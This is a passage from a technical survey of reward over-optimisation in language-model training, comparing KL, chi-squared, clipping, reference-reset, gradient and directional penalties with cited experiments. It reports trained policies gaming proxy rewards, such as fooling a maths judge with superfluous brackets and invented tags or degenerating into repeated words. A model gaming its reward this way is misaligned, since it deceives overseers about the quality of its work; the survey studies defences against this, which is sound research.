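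The search found no exploit that needs only a small divergence, but it covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, since the two components of the score, true quality and error, could in principle offset each other.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) broadly agree with earlier work about ordinary prompts. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, they report that widely used open reward models often appear light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, under a KL penalty, to attack an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with token sequences that didn't have to be meaningful. The upper tail of the scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution.

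That is not enough to show a heavy tail in the strict sense, because an exponential distribution would also exceed the normal benchmark. The measurement also describes an attacking policy's answers, whereas the theorem concerns how rare such answers are under the reference policy. But the measurement does show that a reward model can look well behaved on ordinary text and still give extreme scores elsewhere.

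Tails may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the tail separately for each prompt from a set of sampled answers.

### Whether training finds such policies

The theorem shows that policies with high proxy reward and tiny divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will reach them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. PPO and GRPO reinforce only answers that the policy has sampled. A run that samples a million answers has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an answer that occurs once in a trillion samples.

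A policy can still reach an extreme answer if smaller steps towards it also raise the reward. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO on a proxy reward. This was a reward model's score, treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues had designed the error to be exploitable and left the rewards unclipped, so the run shows that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

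They also suspect that steering a run towards a fixed divergence makes the problem more likely. Once exploits receive enormous scores, using the allowed divergence to make them slightly more frequent raises the proxy reward more than improving ordinary answers does.

Selecting the highest-scoring answers can fail even without training or a KL penalty. If a score is the sum of true reward and independent error, and only the error has a heavy tail, then a very high score is usually due to the error. In simulations of best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, true reward kept rising when the error was normally distributed. When the error followed a lognormal or Student's t distribution, true reward rose and then declined, in most cases from around 100 or 1,000 samples. The error's standard deviation was only half that of the true reward, so a reward model that is accurate on typical answers can still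 fail under strong selection.

### What chi-squared divergence charges for rare answers

Since a KL penalty can be too cheap for rare answers, several researchers have proposed replacing or supplementing it with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)$$

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence both average a penalty over the policy's answers. If training has made an answer w times as likely, the penalty is ln w for KL and w − 1 for chi-squared.

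| Increase in the answer's probability | KL charge | Chi-squared charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69 | 1 |
| 20 times | 3.0 | 19 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 999 |
| 10 million times | 16.1 | about 10 million |

The last row is the Pareto example. The policy produces those answers once in 100,000 samples, so they contribute 0.00016 to the KL divergence but 100 to the chi-squared divergence. Raising the threshold to a billion reduces the KL contribution almost to zero, while the chi-squared contribution stays at 100. However, the chi-squared divergence doesn't protect against every heavy tail. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, which still has a finite average, the chi-squared contribution also falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

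Under a chi-squared penalty, the factor that multiplies each reference probability rises linearly with reward, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty, and answers below a certain reward get zero probability. The table applies both penalties to the three summaries of the gymnastics post. The same β doesn't give different divergences the same strength, so β is chosen separately for each penalty to give equal proxy reward.

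| | Reference | KL, β = 0.545 | Chi-squared, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 70% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Accurate summary | 29% | 62.5% | 79.0% |
| Padded summary | 1% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average true reward | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0 | 2.25 | 1.46 |

The chi-squared policy is further from the reference policy in nats but has almost twice the true reward, because it gains its score mostly from the accurate summary, which was already common. This advantage depends on the overrated padded summaries being rare. If they had been common and accurate ones rare, the chi-squared penalty would have favoured padding. The penalty also doesn't eliminate over-optimisation, since at β = 0.005 or below the policy writes only padded summaries.

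Zhang and colleagues tested a related penalty in GRPO runs of up to 1,500 steps. They used Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence as order 1 and ln(1 + χ²) as order 2. To create heavy tails artificially, they raised the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 but leaves a score of 1 unchanged. They then tracked the score from a stronger reward model that was not used in training. This score rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with orders 2 to 10.

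These runs all used β = 1 for every order. A higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the KL runs had the weakest penalty. Some of the added stability at higher orders may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better distributed one. Testing several values of β for each order would help separate the two effects.

### A correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a chi-squared penalty from a new definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the base policy's has not hacked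 its reward.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy optimised for speed blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway can drive freely, while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

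Let r be the correlation under the base policy. Write G for the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ for the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and their correlation there is r, then the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy at chi-squared divergence χ² from the base policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). The rest of the proxy gain is r times the gain in true reward.

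In the three-summary example, r is 0.68. For the chi-squared policy in the table, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.42. For the KL policy, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.08, and the actual gain is almost exactly that. At the weak KL penalty of β = 0.2 from the earlier example, χ² is about 69 and the bound guarantees no gain at all.

A developer could in principle use the bound to check a run without measuring the final policy's true reward, but would need a good estimate of r from the base policy. The bound also requires both rewards to have finite variance, so it doesn't cover the Pareto example. There may also be no policy for which it guarantees a gain.

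Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty measures. An ordinary KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation, whereas theirs compares how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. These frequencies can't be computed directly, so a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and its output is used to estimate the divergence.

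The table shows median true reward over five random seeds, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
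| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement comes from comparing states, and the choice of divergence makes little difference. In the tomato environment, a small grid world, the improvement requires both comparing states and changing the divergence.

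The chat model has no separate results for states because each run produced a single answer to a prompt. The state at each step is just the text so far, which the policy's own choices determine, so comparing whole answers also compares the states. The two comparisons could differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The evidence for chi-squared divergence in chat is one comparison, in which it reached a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81 for KL. That difference is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation across seeds, which was 0.27. Chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and in these experiments chi-squared penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths. The true reward here was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack that model too.

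### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to training on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO's loss compares β ln w for the chosen and rejected answers, where w is again the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. Their method, χPO, replaces ln w with

$$\phi(w)=w+\ln w$$

and clips the difference between the two answers' values. For an answer that has become 20 times as likely, ln w is 3.0 and φ(w) is 23.0. To express a given reward gap, χPO therefore needs a much smaller change in probability than DPO.

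The new function corresponds to a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL divergence. A chi-squared penalty alone can set an answer's probability to zero, and that answer's reward can then no longer be calculated from the policy. The KL term keeps every probability positive, so the policy can still be trained directly on the comparisons.

If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the combined penalty makes no answer more than 1 + R/β times as likely as before, up to a constant factor. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is about e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

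Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the trained policy π̂. For any comparison policy π*, with a suitable β and with high probability, the shortfall in average true reward satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here J is average true reward, n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and V limits the reward gaps a policy can imply. The sign ≲ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the reference policy, so it measures how well the data cover π*. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Guarantees for DPO typically depend on the worst-covered policy among all the candidates, because DPO might choose a policy whose answers the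 data barely cover.

The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy generated the compared answers, and that the candidate policies include the ideal policy for the combined penalty. The best β depends on C, which a developer doesn't know in advance, though a default choice gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the formula is more useful for showing what the shortfall depends on than for predicting its size.

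In the experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

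At the standard setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. χPO does better when training is too long or the penalty too weak, partly because it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so the same β restrains the policy more. Even so, χPO's win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8.5 points between one pass and four. The experiment shows little benefit from switching to χPO for a developer who can tune β and stop at the right time, but a mistake in either choice does much less harm with χPO.

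## Limits on each update, moving reference models and gradient penalties

The KL and chi-squared penalties measure distance from a fixed policy. Algorithms such as PPO also limit how far the policy can move in one update, but they measure this limit from the policy that generated the current batch of answers. Suppose a policy writes a certain token 1% of the time, and each batch raises that probability by a fifth. After 25 batches the probability is 95%. For that token, the divergence between one batch's policy and the next never exceeds 0.11 nats, but the divergence from the starting policy reaches 4.2 nats.

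Researchers call both kinds of limit a trust region, which can be confusing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for the KL penalty, which is measured against the starting model. PPO's limit is an approximate trust region around the policy that generated the latest answers.

### PPO's clipped ratio

For each token in a sampled answer, PPO computes the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. If the advantage is A, the token contributes

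$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the training objective. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

| Advantage A | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped version | Contribution | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | becomes likelier |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push |
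| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | becomes likelier |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | becomes less likely |

When a token's contribution is the clipped value, a small change in its ratio does not affect the objective, so the token stops influencing the update. The clip never blocks a change that would bring the ratio back towards 1. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound because it excludes gains from moving the ratio outside the range but includes losses.

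A token's ratio can still leave the clipping range, because a single large gradient step can carry it past 1.2 before the clip has any effect, and updates for other tokens change the same parameters. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a well-defined limit on divergence.

The clip may also have little effect. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is 1 unless the generation and training software compute probabilities differently. Ratios move away from 1 only if training takes several steps on the same answers. In the preference-training runs of *Back to Basics* (2024), removing the clip slightly improved performance. The clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, so it can't be what keeps the policy near its starting point in runs like these.

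### Limiting the probability that moves

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the next-token distribution has changed. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. When a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. A fall from 99% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows, even though 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens.

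Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), measures how much probability has moved. Its simplest form blocks an update if the token's probability has already changed by more than a threshold in the direction of the update. In the second example, a threshold of 0.15 would block any further fall, while a threshold of 0.2, which they used in most of their larger runs, would narrowly allow it.

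DPPO's main purpose is to keep training stable. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. Runs without a limit eventually collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. Blocking updates that had cut the probability of a token in a low-scoring answer by more than 0.5 was enough to prevent the collapse. These updates made up at most 0.5% of the total.

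*Back to Basics* found no need for such a limit, but the set-ups differ. Qi and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch, and their generation software computed slightly different probabilities from their training software. This kind of collapse also differs from over-optimisation, because the measured reward falls too.

Qi and colleagues then trained models against a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, DPPO reached a proxy reward of 51.3 at step 150, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. At step 450 the scores were 70.3 and 45.2. The DPPO policy from step 150 had a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval. Later versions had higher proxy rewards but did worse on AlpacaEval, and Qi and colleagues attribute this decline to reward hacking.

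A more accurate limit on each update therefore let the policy raise its proxy reward faster but did not prevent over-optimisation. The win rate at step 150 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used AlpacaEval itself to decide which version to report.

### When the clip stops working in image models

A broken limit on each update can make over-optimisation worse. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, studied models that turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. At each step the network predicts an average for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds some noise. GRPO compares the probability of the resulting image under the current and previous policies:

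$$\ln\rho=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{s}$$

Here Δμ is the difference between the two policies' predicted averages, s is the standard deviation of the added noise, and z is the random draw that produced that noise. The second term averages to zero and the first is never positive, so the average of ln ρ is below zero.

In their measurements, the ratio for good images never reached the upper limit at any step, so nothing stopped the policy from making them ever more likely. The lower limit took effect only at the last step, where the added noise is smallest.

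The formula explains only part of this. For any model, including a language model, the average of ln ρ over the old policy's samples is minus a KL divergence, so it falls below zero. The true ratio still averages exactly 1. Wang and colleagues report that the average ratio itself shifts downward, which could happen if the software averages log probabilities over the many numbers in an image instead of adding them.

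Their correction adds the first term back and multiplies the result by s, which leaves −Δμ·z. This centres the log ratio on zero and makes its spread more similar across steps. They also reweight the steps so that none dominates training. This change reduced the ratio of the largest gradient to the smallest from about 20 to about 2.5.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux.1-dev. There were three proxy rewards: GenEval, which checks by rule whether a picture contains the requested objects; a test of text rendering; and PickScore, a model of human preferences. The gold score averages three learned measures of image quality, and the untrained model scores 1.

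| Model | Proxy reward | Steps | Proxy: ordinary | Proxy: corrected | Gold: ordinary | Gold: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion | Text rendering | 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion | PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux | GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux | Text rendering | 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

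The correction improved the gold score in every setting and barely changed the proxy reward. But on GenEval, Stable Diffusion still ended well below its starting quality. The benefit was also small for PickScore, the only learned preference reward in the table. With PickScore, the gold score rose even under the ordinary method, although that method produced pictures with nearly identical faces and distorted bodies. The gold score therefore failed to reflect some of the damage.

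Human raters compared 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and text-rendering runs and clearly favoured the corrected method on overall quality. Wang and colleagues also used lower learning rates for their method, which may have contributed to the improvement. They acknowledge that restoring the clip can't eliminate reward hacking caused by errors in the reward model.

### Letting the reference follow the policy

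A fixed reference has a different drawback. It penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones, and it keeps doing so however well the policy performs. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference follow the policy in DPO and two related methods. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the two versions are

$$\text{soft: }\ \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\ \text{ after every step}\qquad\qquad \text{hard: }\ \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\theta\ \text{ every }\tau\text{ steps}$$

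In the soft version, the starting model's share of the reference shrinks quickly. With α = 0.6, it is only 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, after ten steps.

The reason for moving the reference model is that DPO's loss flattens as training widens the gap between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A pair's weight in the update falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.018 at a gap of 4. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, which shifts probability to answers outside the data, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets every gap to 0 and every weight to 0.5. In a small artificial problem, moving the reference reduced the probability of answers outside the data, whereas ordinary DPO increased it.

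They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. KTO, the third method, is a variant that weighs losses more heavily than gains.

| Method | Fixed reference | Soft update, α = 0.8 | Hard update, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

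Gorbatovski and colleagues took the figures for fixed references from an earlier paper and copied its set-up, so small differences in training could account for part of the gain. On Arena-Hard, the improvements for DPO and IPO were smaller, between 1.6 and 5.4 points.

The right speed for the reference varies greatly between tasks. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the version with τ = 512 in 47.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and ordinary DPO in 42.0%. References that followed the model more closely did much worse. With τ = 64, the moving reference won only 30.4% of comparisons and lost 59.6%. With α = 0.8, the value that worked well for Llama, it lost 75.4%.

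Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared policies at equal divergence from the starting model, using GPT-4's ratings of answers to 150 provocative prompts. Quality reached a higher peak with a moving reference than with a fixed one, and the peak came at a larger divergence. The policy with a moving reference still moved far from the starting model, but its answers there were better than those of a policy with a fixed reference.

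### Reference resets in reinforcement learning

Ackermann and colleagues applied the hard update to GRPO with a separate reward model. Others had introduced such resets of the reference model in long training runs on reasoning tasks to stop the KL penalty from outweighing the reward.

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. The optimal policy in the first stage multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages,

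$$\pi_k(y)\ \propto\ \pi_1(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₁ is the starting policy. A single stage at strength β/k has the same optimum.

In the earlier example with three kinds of summary, a penalty of β = 1 lets the padded summary rise from 1% to 4.7%. Resetting the reference model four times, each time after training has settled, would raise it to 16%, 38%, 64% and finally 83%, the same level that a single stage with β = 0.2 would reach. Average true reward would fall below its starting value by the end of the third stage.

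Resets worked better in experiments than this calculation suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained a reward model on 278,496 pairs of Reddit summaries that a larger gold model had labelled. They then compared two 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies, one trained at β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps and the other at β = 0.06 without resets. By the formula, the two should match after five stages, at step 1,000. The paper compares them at step 1,200, when their proxy rewards were similar but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

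The next table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, moving reference | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

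Resets gave large gains in three of the four cases. Moving the reference model in DPO made little difference, unlike in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried reducing β to β/k in stage k while keeping the original reference model, which gives each stage the same optimum as resets would. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. The weaker penalty therefore explains only part of the advantage of resets, and the rest must come from the path that training takes.

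### Flat and sharp maxima

Their explanation is that resets lead the policy into flatter maxima, where small changes to its parameters barely reduce the proxy reward. At a sharp maximum, the policy relies on answers that score far higher than very similar ones. If similar answers deserve similar rewards, many of those high scores must be errors.

Two propositions make this argument precise. The first shows that a policy at a sufficiently flat maximum rarely produces two similar answers with very different scores. It holds when answers are points in a continuous space, the policy draws them from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and the reward model's score changes smoothly from point to point. The policy must also be able to shift its average answer in any direction by adjusting its parameters.

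The second proposition assumes that the true rewards of two answers differ by at most L times the distance between them. Let P be the probability that two sampled answers lie within distance δ of each other but have scores more than K apart, where K is greater than Lδ. The reward model's loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

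For example, suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most 0.5, but in 10% of all sampled pairs the answers are similar and the reward model scores them more than 2 points apart. The excess loss is then at least 2 × (0.881 − 0.622)² × 0.1, or about 0.013.

The bound shows that sharp differences imply errors, but the reward model may still be inaccurate for a policy without them. Ackermann and colleagues say that their argument doesn't rule out maxima that are flat but wrong. If the reward model has any, favouring flatness could even cause reward hacking. They didn't see this happen and know of no reward with the problem.

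A bias towards length could plausibly go unnoticed, because a slightly longer answer usually gets a slightly higher score, with no sudden jump to reveal the error. The preference experiments limited answers to 106 tokens, so they were unlikely to expose such a bias.

The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Text has no obvious measure of distance, and adding "not" to a summary changes one word but can make it false. The researchers suggest measuring distance by meaning, and rely mainly on experiments to support the connection. In a run with resets, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. The sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers fell along with the gradient. Longer stages may have worked better because a run that resets as soon as the reward levels off would miss most of the improvement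 in accuracy.

### A penalty on the gradient

Resets need many extra training steps, so Ackermann and colleagues also penalise steepness directly. They drop the KL penalty and maximise

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters θ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would require second derivatives, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients. Training code minimises a loss, here minus the reward. The code first computes the loss gradient g₁ at the current parameters. It then moves the parameters by h times g₁, where h is 0.001, and computes a second gradient, g₂, from the same answers. Finally, it restores the original parameters and updates them with

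$$g=g_1+\gamma\,\frac{g_2-g_1}{h}$$

Adding g₁ to the parameters raises the loss, so the temporary move is a small step away from higher reward. Suppose a model has one parameter, g₁ is 2.00 and g₂ is 1.99, so the slope gets steeper towards higher reward. With γ = 0.03, the combined gradient is 2.00 − 0.03 × 0.01/0.001, or 1.70. The update is 15% smaller than it would be without the penalty, which slows the policy's approach to a narrow peak.

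The method adds little computing time because it reuses the answers. In one set of mathematics runs, the penalty increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The method also doesn't need a reference model.

In the main preference experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled comparisons of answers to general instructions and later judged the trained Qwen 2.5 policies. The table shows the policies' win rates against reference answers, using the best strength tried for each penalty.

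| Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers repeated the whole process, including reward model training, twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2% for the gradient penalty.

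These figures come from runs that the team stopped early, using win rates on the training prompts. They show that training with the gradient penalty can produce a better policy, but not that the quality would last if training continued.

The gradient penalty also did not always perform best. In a side experiment on Reddit summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its highest score was 58.4%. If that is the same win-rate measure used in the earlier summarisation table, it is below the 62.2% for GRPO with a fixed reference and the 78.1% for resets.

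The largest gains came when a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. The judge was given the correct solution, but without a penalty the policies learned to fool it with superfluous brackets and invented tags. The share of test questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy answered correctly fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5%, and with the gradient penalty 67.8%. The team didn't tune either penalty for these runs, so a better choice of β might narrow the gap.

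In the same setting, an unpenalised policy's gradient grew as the hacking began. Flat but wrong maxima wouldn't give this warning.

### Keeping updates to trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that penalising the gradient controls the size of updates but not their direction. They compared a run with reward hacking to a clean one, measuring how similar the main direction of parameter change at step 20 was to that at step 80 in each run. The average similarity was around 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the run with reward hacking.

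Their method first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and records how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition splits that change into separate directions, ordered by size. The method keeps the K largest and uses them to filter each gradient G during reinforcement learning:

$$G_{\text{trusted}}=U\,\Lambda\,U^{\top}G$$

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ weights each one in proportion to its share of the clean change. The filter discards every part of the gradient outside these directions.

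Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompts, and measured true reward on problems without it. One epoch is a single pass over the 24,379 training examples. SAM is another method that favours flat maxima.

| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
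| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The gradient penalty delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A loophole that raises the reward of any answer that uses it may be the kind of flat region where the reward is wrong that Ackermann and colleagues warn about.

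The results for trusted directions look much better, but the table stops after two epochs, which is only about 190 steps judging by the batch size. Deng and colleagues report that the versions with five and ten directions stayed free of hacking until step 200, and that the version with one direction didn't reach the high proxy rewards typical of hacking within 400 steps. They therefore describe the method as delaying reward hacking. Some of the delay may come from slower learning, since the filter removes much of each gradient.

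This self-described preliminary study covers one model and one planted loophole. Its method also needs clean examples. In mathematics these can be correct solutions, but the nearest equivalent in preference training is human-written answers, and directions learned from those might already favour length or a particular style.

### Whether the limits hold over a whole run

None of these methods sets a fixed limit on how far the policy can move in a run of any length.

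| Method | What it restrains | Effect on total drift |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's clip, with or without the GRPO-Guard correction | Change in probability ratios since the last batch | Slows it |
| DPPO | Probability moved since the last batch | Slows it |
| Moving reference in DPO | Divergence from a recent policy | Slows it; the starting model loses its hold |
| Reference resets | Divergence from the policy at the last reset | Limits it only if the resets stop |
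| Gradient penalty | Steepness of the proxy reward | Sets no limit on distance |
| Trusted directions | Directions of parameter change | Sets no limit on distance within them |

With resets, the formula for k stages gives the optimum at penalty strength β/k. This optimum can't have a lower penalised reward than the starting policy, so its divergence from the start is at most k/β times the gain in proxy reward. If β is 0.3 and the proxy reward can rise by at most 3 points, the limit is 10 nats per stage, or 50 nats after five stages.

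A developer can limit the policy's total distance from the original model by fixing the number of stages in advance, or by adding a weak penalty on that distance. Elastic Reset, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, resets the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's parameters, periodically replaces the policy with that average, and restarts the average from the initial model. Each replacement pulls the policy back towards the initial model, whereas a reference reset makes the current policy the new reference.

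## Scoring several dimensions of quality separately and weighting them

Limits on how far the policy can move slow improvements as well as exploitation of the reward model. Another defence changes the reward itself by scoring several dimensions of quality separately, such as accuracy, readability and length, and combining the scores into one advantage. If one score has an exploitable error, the others can keep the policy from exploiting it if they have enough weight. A score's effective weight depends on how the training code combines the scores, and can be very different from what the developer intended.

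### The most variable reward sets the direction

The simplest recipe adds the rewards and applies GRPO to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed that this favours whichever reward varies most among the answers to a prompt. If the rewards are independent of each other, the correlation between reward R_i and the advantage A is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}}$$

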